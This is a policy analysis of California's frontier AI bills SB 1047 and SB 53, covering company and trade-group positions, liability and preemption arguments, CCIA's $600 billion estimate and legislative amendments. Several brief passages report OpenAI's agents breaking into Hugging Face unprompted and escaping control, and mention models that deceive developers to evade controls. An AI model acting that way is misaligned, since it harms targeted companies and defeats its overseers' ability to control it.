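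Employees also have money at stake. Critics suspect that large AI companies call for safety measures to keep smaller rivals out, and many employees own shares that would benefit. The Next Web described this as an accusation, not a proven motive. It is also unclear which policy a selfish shareholder would prefer, because a coordinated slowdown could protect today's leaders but delay the revenue their valuations depend on. The suspicion fits some employees better than others. Kokotajlo put his equity at risk to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, and the DeepMind employees who backed SB 1047 supported imposing costs on their own employer. An executive who signs a letter that the company endorses gives up much less.

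Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to "Pacing the Frontier": "It is their company. They could just stop." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he knew didn't want a pause now, but wanted the option of one with a third party's support. The usual defence is that a company that stops alone gives way to less careful rivals. This is a good reason not to abandon frontier research altogether, but a weaker one for refusing every unilateral precaution, since Altman said OpenAI had paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach.

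In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies for four specific commitments. Three months later, around 120 supported a law that OpenAI opposed. In July 2026, more than a thousand signed a statement that contained no requests to their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, which made it safer to sign and less of a challenge to them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi agreed that the wording was soft but thought stronger language would have attracted fewer signatures.

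The companies' endorsements may still prove useful. OpenAI said that frontier development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, and legislators can quote this if the company later opposes a bill to make such a slowdown possible. Employees still had some reason for caution despite their companies' approval, since almost a quarter of the original signatories stayed anonymous. Meta's 62 signatures are better evidence of independent conviction than Anthropic's 533, because Meta employees had less protection. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

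## Who opposes these bills, and do AI companies act as one?

In letters dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, stricter. CCIA, a technology trade group that had opposed both bills, was still campaigning for a single national standard at the end of 2026.

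### The opposing camp

Trade associations organised much of the opposition to SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led one coalition. In August 2024, another group of organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill, including NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a centre-left technology industry coalition. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, so a developer can benefit from its opposition without signing anything. However, the associations' positions do not necessarily reflect their members' views. Chamber of Progress says in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

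Investors had a more direct stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that it held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter attacking the bill's "vague language", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

Academics and Democrats in Congress made the opposition harder to dismiss as self-interest. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote against the bill in *Fortune*, and AI researchers from seven University of California campuses signed a statement opposing it. The Democrats included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and two San Francisco Bay Area representatives, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. In its own letter, OpenAI quoted Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and noted that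 Pelosi and other California members had taken the "rare step" of asking Newsom for a veto.

Although Lofgren opposed SB 1047, she supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). SB 53 began with those two ideas the following year.

### Should a developer answer for someone else's crime?

SB 1047 would have allowed courts to hold a developer partly responsible for a catastrophe someone caused with its model if the developer had not taken reasonable care. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball. A hacker who speaks broken English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email from the IT director of a wastewater plant, then uses it to steal passwords. The hacker wrote all the malicious code himself, and someone teaching staff to recognise scams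 could have used the same email. Ball compared holding the developer responsible to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

Anthropic had answered a similar comparison a month before its letter to Newsom, in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic (2024) agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent it. But developers can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic concluded that developers had a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

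This reply works well for a request to make a pathogen more contagious, which a model can often recognise as dangerous, but badly for Ball's email, where nothing in the request reveals the crime. A sensible court might find that the developer had taken reasonable care in Ball's case, but the company would still have to defend itself.

In a joint veto request, the trade association CCIA (2024) and its allies argued more broadly that laws should regulate how people use a technology rather than how it is developed. Andreessen Horowitz added that creating biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Supporters replied that terrorists ignore rules for users, and that criminal law usually punishes attackers only after the damage is done. Both sides' arguments about liability have little bearing on SB 53, which does not make developers liable for their customers' crimes.

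### Would the rules stop companies from releasing open models?

Some companies publish their models' weights so anyone can download, study and modify them. Lofgren pointed out that small companies often build on these models because they cannot afford to train their own. She argued that developers would stop releasing weights if they were liable for what strangers did with their models. She also objected to the bill's requirement for a way to shut a model down, arguing that few entrepreneurs would build a product on a model its developer could switch off.

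According to CalChamber, Li asked how computer science students would learn without access to suitable models, and said that restricting open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Supporters often answered such fears by pointing out that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. That does not address Li's concern, because her students don't train such models but study the ones that large companies give away.

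Supporters' better reply was that nobody can recall released weights, so if a model can help someone kill thousands of people, the law is meant to discourage its release. The dispute therefore depends on how dangerous open models are. Lofgren accepted that the risks might one day justify such precautions, but cited a July 2024 federal report that advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, though it would need revising as the models improved.

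### How much evidence should legislators wait for?

NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories called the harms in SB 1047 "theoretical" because nobody had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. Chamber of Progress compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Anthropic conceded in July 2024 that most existing systems could not yet do such harm, but expected they soon would. In August it warned of serious misuse in as little as one to three years.

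The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence here, because none would have happened whether AI was safe or just not yet capable of causing one. NetChoice's case was also weakened later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, showing that models could attack real companies without anyone telling them to. Nobody died, so the incident does not settle the argument about mass casualties, but it makes loss of control much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

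Lofgren's version of the objection was stronger because it held even if the risk was real. SB 1047 relied on tests and federal guidance that did not yet exist, so a developer might not know what it had to do. Anthropic agreed with much of this, saying it had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a plan but let them decide the contents, with liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 roughly follows the first part of that approach, requiring a published plan and largely letting developers decide which tests to run.

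### Conflicting state rules

A company that operates nationwide may have to comply with 50 different sets of state laws. At a December 2026 panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that such inconsistencies hurt small businesses most. Even ARI (2025), which supports AI regulation, accepted that a single federal rule would in principle simplify compliance.

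OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 argued instead that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for a small number of experts. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to state agencies. But it never claimed that it could not carry out the required tests.

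Supporters argue that states have acted because Congress hasn't. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, told the same panel that states could try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. He thought courts could resolve direct contradictions under ordinary preemption law, without Congress removing state rules in advance.

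The complaint about conflicting rules is more convincing when applied to AI laws in general than to frontier laws. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had adopted rules similar enough for OpenAI to describe them as steps towards a "de facto national standard". A developer that publishes one good safety plan can probably use most of it in all three states.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

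CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding inconsistent state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

Cheaper contractors account for $39 billion of this. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He uses an estimate from CCIA's own research that AI makes workers who use it 15 per cent more productive. He assumes that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20 per cent, and multiplies the two figures to get a 3 per cent productivity gain. He also assumes that competition would make contractors pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

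The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That would be worth about $660 billion in 2035, with smaller gains in earlier years. He assumes the government would collect 17.3 per cent of these gains in tax.

Wagener's arithmetic is correct, but he attributes to preemption all the benefit that Penn Wharton's researchers projected from AI itself. His table labels the economy with AI's gains "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compares it with a baseline that has none of them. That comparison would make sense only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers also estimated that AI might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same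 decade, though they called it premature to make such an estimate. CCIA expects preemption alone to help the budget more than that.

If Wagener had also applied his assumed 20 per cent increase to the tax estimate, the extra revenue would have been about $112 billion. Even that figure would depend on a guess about how far state laws slow adoption. The result also depends heavily on the choice of forecasts. His May 2025 estimate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), used the same method with different forecasts and put the savings at up to $269 billion.

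Neither estimate subtracts the value of any harm that state laws prevent. Both also cover state AI laws as a whole, including the 131 that Wagener counted in 2025, so they are almost no use for estimating the cost of a frontier law like SB 53.

### Do safety laws protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest firms, shapes regulation to its own advantage. One group that Chamber of Progress listed as an opponent of SB 1047 called the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". Andreessen Horowitz explained how this could happen even if nobody planned it. Large companies already have "armies of lawyers", while a start-up would have to hire expensive outside counsel, leaving less money for building models.

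Wiener answered that the bill exempted models costing less than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised well over that amount. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a model, and a company that has raised $100 million has not necessarily spent it all on training one. The firm had a stronger argument when it complained that the bill set no minimum cost for some modified versions of large models. Anthropic also wanted a clearer threshold for companies that adapt somebody else's model.

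The best evidence against the charge that the largest AI companies want regulation to protect them from competition is that Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047 in 2024. They would hardly have done so if they had expected the bill to give them that protection. Meta said it would deter innovation. According to The Markup, Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta.

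The charge became more plausible in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

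Small start-ups fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, so they would not have to pay for this monitoring unless California lowered the threshold. The requirement would mainly disadvantage companies just above it, which would have to meet the same standards as OpenAI with much less money. OpenAI's suggestions could therefore hurt some competitors, but not the two-person start-ups usually cited in the argument about a regulatory moat.

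### How the companies' positions changed

Anthropic did not support the original SB 1047. In a July 2024 letter, it took a "support if amended" position, which is milder than "oppose unless amended", and promised support only if legislators made all its changes. Anthropic wanted to drop the proposed state agency for frontier models, allow 15 days rather than 72 hours for incident reports, and remove contractors from the whistleblower clause. It also wanted to delete the rules on cloud pricing, which mattered to one of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and its own version, and did not fully endorse it.

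Anthropic was less hesitant a year later. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, days before the legislature's deadline, and praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of technical requirements (Anthropic, 2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED he had worried that SB 1047's tests would become outdated. SB 53 contains several things Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents and the exclusion of contractors. But it does not include the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

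OpenAI took longer to change. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom without mentioning SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to federal testing. The proposal would have avoided some duplication, but it could also have let a company meet California's requirements by agreeing to federal tests, which would not by themselves have protected whistleblowers.

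By the following summer OpenAI was treating state laws as a model. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on what the state laws had in common. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois laws, including Illinois's requirement for independent audits. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national regulation.

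| Date | Company | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047 | Would support the bill only with substantial amendments |
| By August 2024 | Google and Meta | SB 1047 | Objected in letters, according to The Markup |
| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047 | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| 21 August 2024 | OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed the bill and wanted federal rules |
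| 11 August 2025 | OpenAI | California's planned rules | Lehane wanted EU or federal commitments to count as compliance |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed the bill but preferred federal rules |
| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI | Federal rules | Proposed a national framework based on state frontier laws |
| 15 July 2026 | OpenAI | SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Lehane praised their common elements and warned against additions |
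| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI | SB 53 | Asked for monitoring and security rules during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | Federal rules and state bills | Lehane called for mandatory national rules and backed state bills until Congress acts |

The positions of Microsoft and xAI are less clear. Anthropic said in 2025 that Microsoft had adopted a safety framework similar to its own, and xAI's head of legal signed the employees' letter supporting SB 1047, but neither is a company position on a bill.

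### Conviction, advantage or one federal law?

A preference for federal rules explains a good deal of OpenAI's conduct. It asked for them in 2024, when it opposed a state bill, and again in 2026, when it praised three state laws. It may have turned to state laws in pursuit of the same aim, because Congress had not passed a law and matching state laws could produce nearly the same rule across much of the country. A continued preference for federal rules would also explain why Lehane, in his July post, warned states against "policy creep" and said that national security reviews belonged with federal experts.

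In August 2024 Anthropic also thought that catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled federally, but it reached a different conclusion because it feared that Congress would not act in time. The two companies disagreed about how long California could safely wait. A preference for one national law also does not explain why OpenAI asked to strengthen SB 53, since that would have made California's rules differ more from those of other states.

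The evidence that it acted from conviction is stronger for Anthropic. It proposed that it be liable if its own poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe, even one that a customer helped to cause, and few companies volunteer for new liability. Still, its proposal would also have removed most penalties before a catastrophe, so Anthropic would have accepted more liability for an unlikely event in return for more freedom until then. Supporting SB 53 was a smaller sacrifice, since Anthropic, according to Amodei, already did much of what the bill required.

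The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents does not explain why the company became more favourable to state regulation. OpenAI published its federal blueprint in June and praised the state laws on 15 July, before it disclosed the attack on 21 July. The attack may explain why it then asked for monitoring during training. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the September announcement with concern about AI accelerating its own development, after some of the company's agents had gone rogue.

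A company seeking an advantage over rivals might want rules that only it can afford to follow, or it might want competitors to bear costs that it already bears. The second motive seems more likely for both Anthropic and OpenAI. It fits Anthropic's worry about competitors cutting back on safety. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gave it a reason to want the same safeguards at other companies. Both also supported exemptions for smaller developers, which would be an odd choice if they mainly wanted to keep start-ups out. Wanting competitors to adopt the same safeguards is self-interested, but it is compatible with believing that the safeguards are necessary.

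OpenAI's new position has separated it from some former allies. In September 2026 it backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Its federal proposal would also require evaluations before companies deploy their most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Schruers was more cautious about audits that December, saying legislators first had to decide what an audit would measure. But OpenAI promised to support state legislation only "until Congress acts", so it could still side with CCIA if Congress passes a federal law and states want to go further.

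## What did the coalition win and lose in California?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, while SB 53 lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as they publish their safety plans and follow them.

### How the legislature changed SB 1047

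The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April 2024 required a developer to decide, before training a large model, whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. A developer that could do so would certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury and avoid most of the bill's other duties. Any other developer would have to protect the model from theft, keep the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol, and could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

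The committee listed 41 supporters, mostly AI safety groups, start-ups and small investors. The nine opponents it listed were all business groups. Its staff wrote that labour organisations backed the bill, but the list includes only one, the Iron Workers. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but praised its plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. By June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it, the number of opponents had grown to 21. The new opponents included the California Land Title Association, a fuel retailers' group and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents traffic-control companies. Few of their members will train a frontier model, so they were probably supporting other business groups, much as unions support one another. The bill had 39 listed supporters, about as many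 as before. SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation had joined the list, while the Iron Workers and the Future of Life Institute no longer appeared on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy offered their support if Wiener amended the bill.

The Assembly committee then rewrote much of the text. It deleted the exemption for safe models, which CalChamber had said nobody could claim because developers could not test a model before training it. Staff also found the exemption confusing. The deletion answered CalChamber's objection but made the bill stricter, because every developer above the threshold now had to assess its models. Developers of open models had feared having to build a kill switch into software that anyone could download, and the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

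The committee also required outside audits. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The new state office would have accredited the auditors, and from 2027 it could have adjusted the computing threshold every year. Because this gave the office considerable power, the committee put a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of it.

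Staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous", but they identified one that might have been impossible to meet. Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The original developer would have stayed responsible for the result unless the customer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the bill's main threshold. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing how its models behaved. A developer might therefore have had to guarantee the safety of a model that somebody else had altered with little training. To address this, the committee let the state office revise the threshold once there was more evidence, which left companies unsure of their obligations until then.

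Wiener amended the bill again in August, partly to meet Anthropic's concerns, and the legislature passed it at the end of the month. The Assembly committee's staff summarised the final bill a year later, describing the board and the audits but no longer mentioning the separate office.

### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". He complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He also wanted the law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", by which he seems to have meant evidence of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

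But Newsom rejected much of the opponents' case. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He said a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The coalition had lost its bill, but the governor had publicly accepted the coalition's main premise, which would have made it awkward for him to reject every later bill on the subject.

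### How SB 53 grew in 2025

Wiener started again with SB 53, a bill that almost nobody opposed. In April 2025 it contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters, none of them a union, and had received no opposition by its deadline. The Senate passed this version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. The bill did not yet require safety plans or incident reports, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that senators supported them.

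The expert working group that Newsom had set up after the veto published its report on 17 June and did not endorse any bill. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies would disclose how they assess and reduce risks, developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The group also recommended wider whistleblower protection and stressed the value of independent evaluation.

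Three weeks later, Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Senate's floor analysis, the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, matched the new clauses to passages in the report. On 16 July the Assembly committee added annual outside audits from 2030 and a duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any incident that posed an imminent threat. It also exempted companies with revenue below $100 million, to spare start-ups. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0.

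SEIU California and the Iron Workers were among the 40 supporters of SB 53 listed in July, when the bill still included audits. The state labour federation had joined them by 9 September, when the Senate's analysts checked the list of supporters. That list also includes the California Democratic Party and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body. Anthropic did not endorse the bill until 8 September, three days after the last round of cuts, and first appears among the 56 supporters in the Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September.

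The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 45 votes to 7. The Senate's analysts recorded this count before the roll call was available, so the final tally may differ slightly.

### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model has dangerous capabilities, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Smaller companies that train a frontier model need publish only basic facts, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

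The law sets no standard for any of these plans. A company could write that it will test for biological weapons once a year, even if most experts think it should test every month, but it must then do what it wrote. It can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The rule works best against a company that quietly ignores its promises, and it does little to constrain one that openly promises little.

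| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train, and some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Liability | Penalties and damages if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Penalties for missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework |
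| Outside audits | Compulsory | None, but developers must disclose how far they used outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down models they controlled | No requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees reporting violations | Employees who manage safety risks, reporting violations or serious dangers |
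| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Cloud companies | Had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model | No requirement |

SB 1047's penalties would have been far larger than SB 53's. Every model originally trained above SB 1047's threshold would have cost more than $100 million in computing power, so the maximum fine for a first offence would have been at least $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, it would have been $100 million. SB 53's maximum is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. However, SB 1047's penalties depended on harm or an imminent threat, while the state can impose SB 53's before anyone is hurt, for instance when a company fails to publish its framework.

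SB 53 also has no dedicated regulator like the Board of Frontier Models. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law. Before the final amendments gave the emergency office the job of receiving reports, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money.

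### What the opponents got in September

In July, the Assembly committee's staff described SB 53 as a "light-touch" bill. By 11 September they called it "very light-touch" and listed a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". CalChamber and its allies had set out their demands in a July letter, before the committee added audits, so the letter can be compared with the changes.

| Provision | After the July hearing | September 2025 | Had the trade associations asked for the change in July? |
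|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | No, the clause did not yet exist |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | No, they objected to thresholds based on a company's size |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | They asked for time to correct violations, not for a lower maximum |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general decides | Legislature decides, with advice from the Department of Technology | Yes |
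| Detail in safety plans | "Specific detail" | A description of the company's approach | Yes |
| Whistleblowing by contractors | Protected | Unprotected | Yes |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state | They wanted less detailed disclosure in general |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | No |

The best-known concessions, on audits, the revenue threshold and the maximum penalty, all changed provisions that had been in the bill for less than two months. The coalition gained safety plans, incident reports and fines compared with the April 2025 bill, but lost a good deal compared with July's version. It also lost nearly everything in SB 1047 that would have let the state overrule a developer's judgement. One change made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties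 to 50.

The staff did not say which opponents had asked legislators to drop the audits. The versions of SB 53 that CalMatters reproduces suggest that Wiener gave up the audits in an amendment before the larger package of 5 September.

The narrower reporting rule drew less notice than the lower fine but may matter more. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The final law requires a report only if the access leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a powerful model's weights, California might not find out until somebody was hurt, although incident reports were meant to let the state intervene earlier. Loss of control must also be reported only if it causes death or injury. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would not have met that test, but the law also covers some models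 that deceive their developers to evade controls.

Two other clauses resemble what the industry wants from Congress. SB 53 bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so its supporters accepted state preemption of local rules while opposing federal preemption of state laws. The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of some state requirements. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a similar provision that August, but the one in the law is narrower because the federal rule must be at least as strict as California's.

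After these concessions, the trade associations CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed unless he amended the bill further. They still wanted 60 days to correct violations, protection from responsibility for models that other companies had modified, and a threshold based on risk. But far fewer business groups fought SB 53 than had fought SB 1047. The Assembly committee listed nine opponents of SB 53 in September 2025, including those that would accept an amended bill, compared with 21 opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024.

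### Why did Newsom sign the second bill?

SB 53 did not address most of the objections in Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. It still applies only to very large models, and its revenue threshold excludes even more developers from the main duties. Its requirements do not depend on whether anyone uses a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom had said that a law must keep pace with the technology, but SB 53 leaves changes to its scope to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let regulators make them. CalChamber and its allies reasonably quoted the veto message against SB 53 in July 2025. Newsom signed it anyway, so his stated objections to SB 1047 cannot have been decisive on their own.

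These objections make more sense against strict rules for large models than against any rules for them. A badly chosen threshold matters less when the law only requires a published plan, so the weaker duties are the most convincing explanation for why Newsom signed. Johnson's CalMatters article, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, cites Encode as saying that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". A governor is unlikely to veto a bill his own staff helped write. Some of the changes that legislative staff attributed to the opposition may therefore have come from Newsom.

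The working group's influence is harder to judge because it pushed in both directions. Its report gave Wiener grounds to add safety plans and incident reports to a bill that had neither, and it gave Newsom the scientific basis he had asked for. But the final law departed from the report where it suited the negotiators. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits. It had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the small Chinese company DeepSeek, but legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The report seems to have determined what the bill covered and made it easier to defend, while bargaining determined how strict it was. The group's leaders were measured in their praise, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

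The sponsors' persistence probably helped SB 53 more than its broader coalition did. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned with a new bill within months of the veto of SB 1047, ready to use the working group's report when it appeared. SB 53 did have more children's and privacy groups among its supporters than SB 1047, as well as the state labour federation. But by September 2024 actors, women's groups and employees of AI companies were asking Newsom to sign SB 1047, and he vetoed it. SAG-AFTRA, which gave the SB 1047 campaign much of its publicity, did not register support for SB 53. If breadth of support had been decisive, Newsom should have found SB 1047 at least as hard to veto.

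Divisions in the industry also helped the bill. In their July letter, the trade associations referred to "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned the legislature against giving some companies an advantage. Anthropic's endorsement then let Newsom sign a bill that a leading developer wanted. But this support is not a separate explanation from the bill being weaker than SB 1047, because Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the earlier bill's technical mandates. Johnson lists OpenAI among the opponents of SB 53, though the committee's list does not include it.

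Many commentators expect Newsom to run for president in 2028, and his signing statement suits a candidate. In it he calls SB 53 a model for the nation, blames the federal government for failing to act, and boasts that California has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. But ambition could equally explain the veto, since a candidate also needs donors in Silicon Valley, so it does little to explain why the two decisions differed. The change in federal policy is a better explanation. In 2024 Newsom had cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work as a reason for caution, but a year later Donald Trump was president and had rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. That strengthened the case for a state law, though not for SB 53 in particular.

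### Did the 2026 laws bring audits back?

SB 53 lost a clause that would have had an independent auditor check every year whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol and send the attorney general a summary within 30 days. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside scrutiny, AB 1405 and SB 813, with backing from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chairs the Assembly committee that added audits to SB 53. The committee delayed the audits until 2030 because there were too few AI auditors, a shortage her bill addresses. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in April 2025, AB 1405 would let AI auditors enrol with the state, list them publicly and hold them to minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. It would also protect some whistleblowers who work for enrolled auditors. That would help outside testers,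 who lost protection under SB 53 when the bill dropped contractors.

A register can make auditors more credible, but it does not require anyone to hire them. Under SB 53, a developer can disclose that it used no outside assessor. If it names one, the public can use the register to check whether that firm has agreed to the state's standards, which is a modest improvement. SB 813, which concerns independent safety assessments, began as a proposal for voluntary certification. The audit clause would also have covered companies that preferred to avoid inspection, whereas voluntary schemes attract those that expect to do well.

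In 2024 the Assembly committee wanted an auditor's certificate before a model's release, and in 2025 it settled for an annual check that would start five years later. The laws of 2026 help create a profession that could do either job, but AB 1405 as first proposed did not require developers to hire its members. Demand for auditors may come from Illinois, whose frontier law requires independent audits. A developer that has to hire an auditor there could choose one from California's register, and might then find it harder to argue against the same requirement in California.

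## How did similar bills fare in other states?

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it until December. By then SB 53 was law, and she used its text to bargain with the New York bill's sponsors.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

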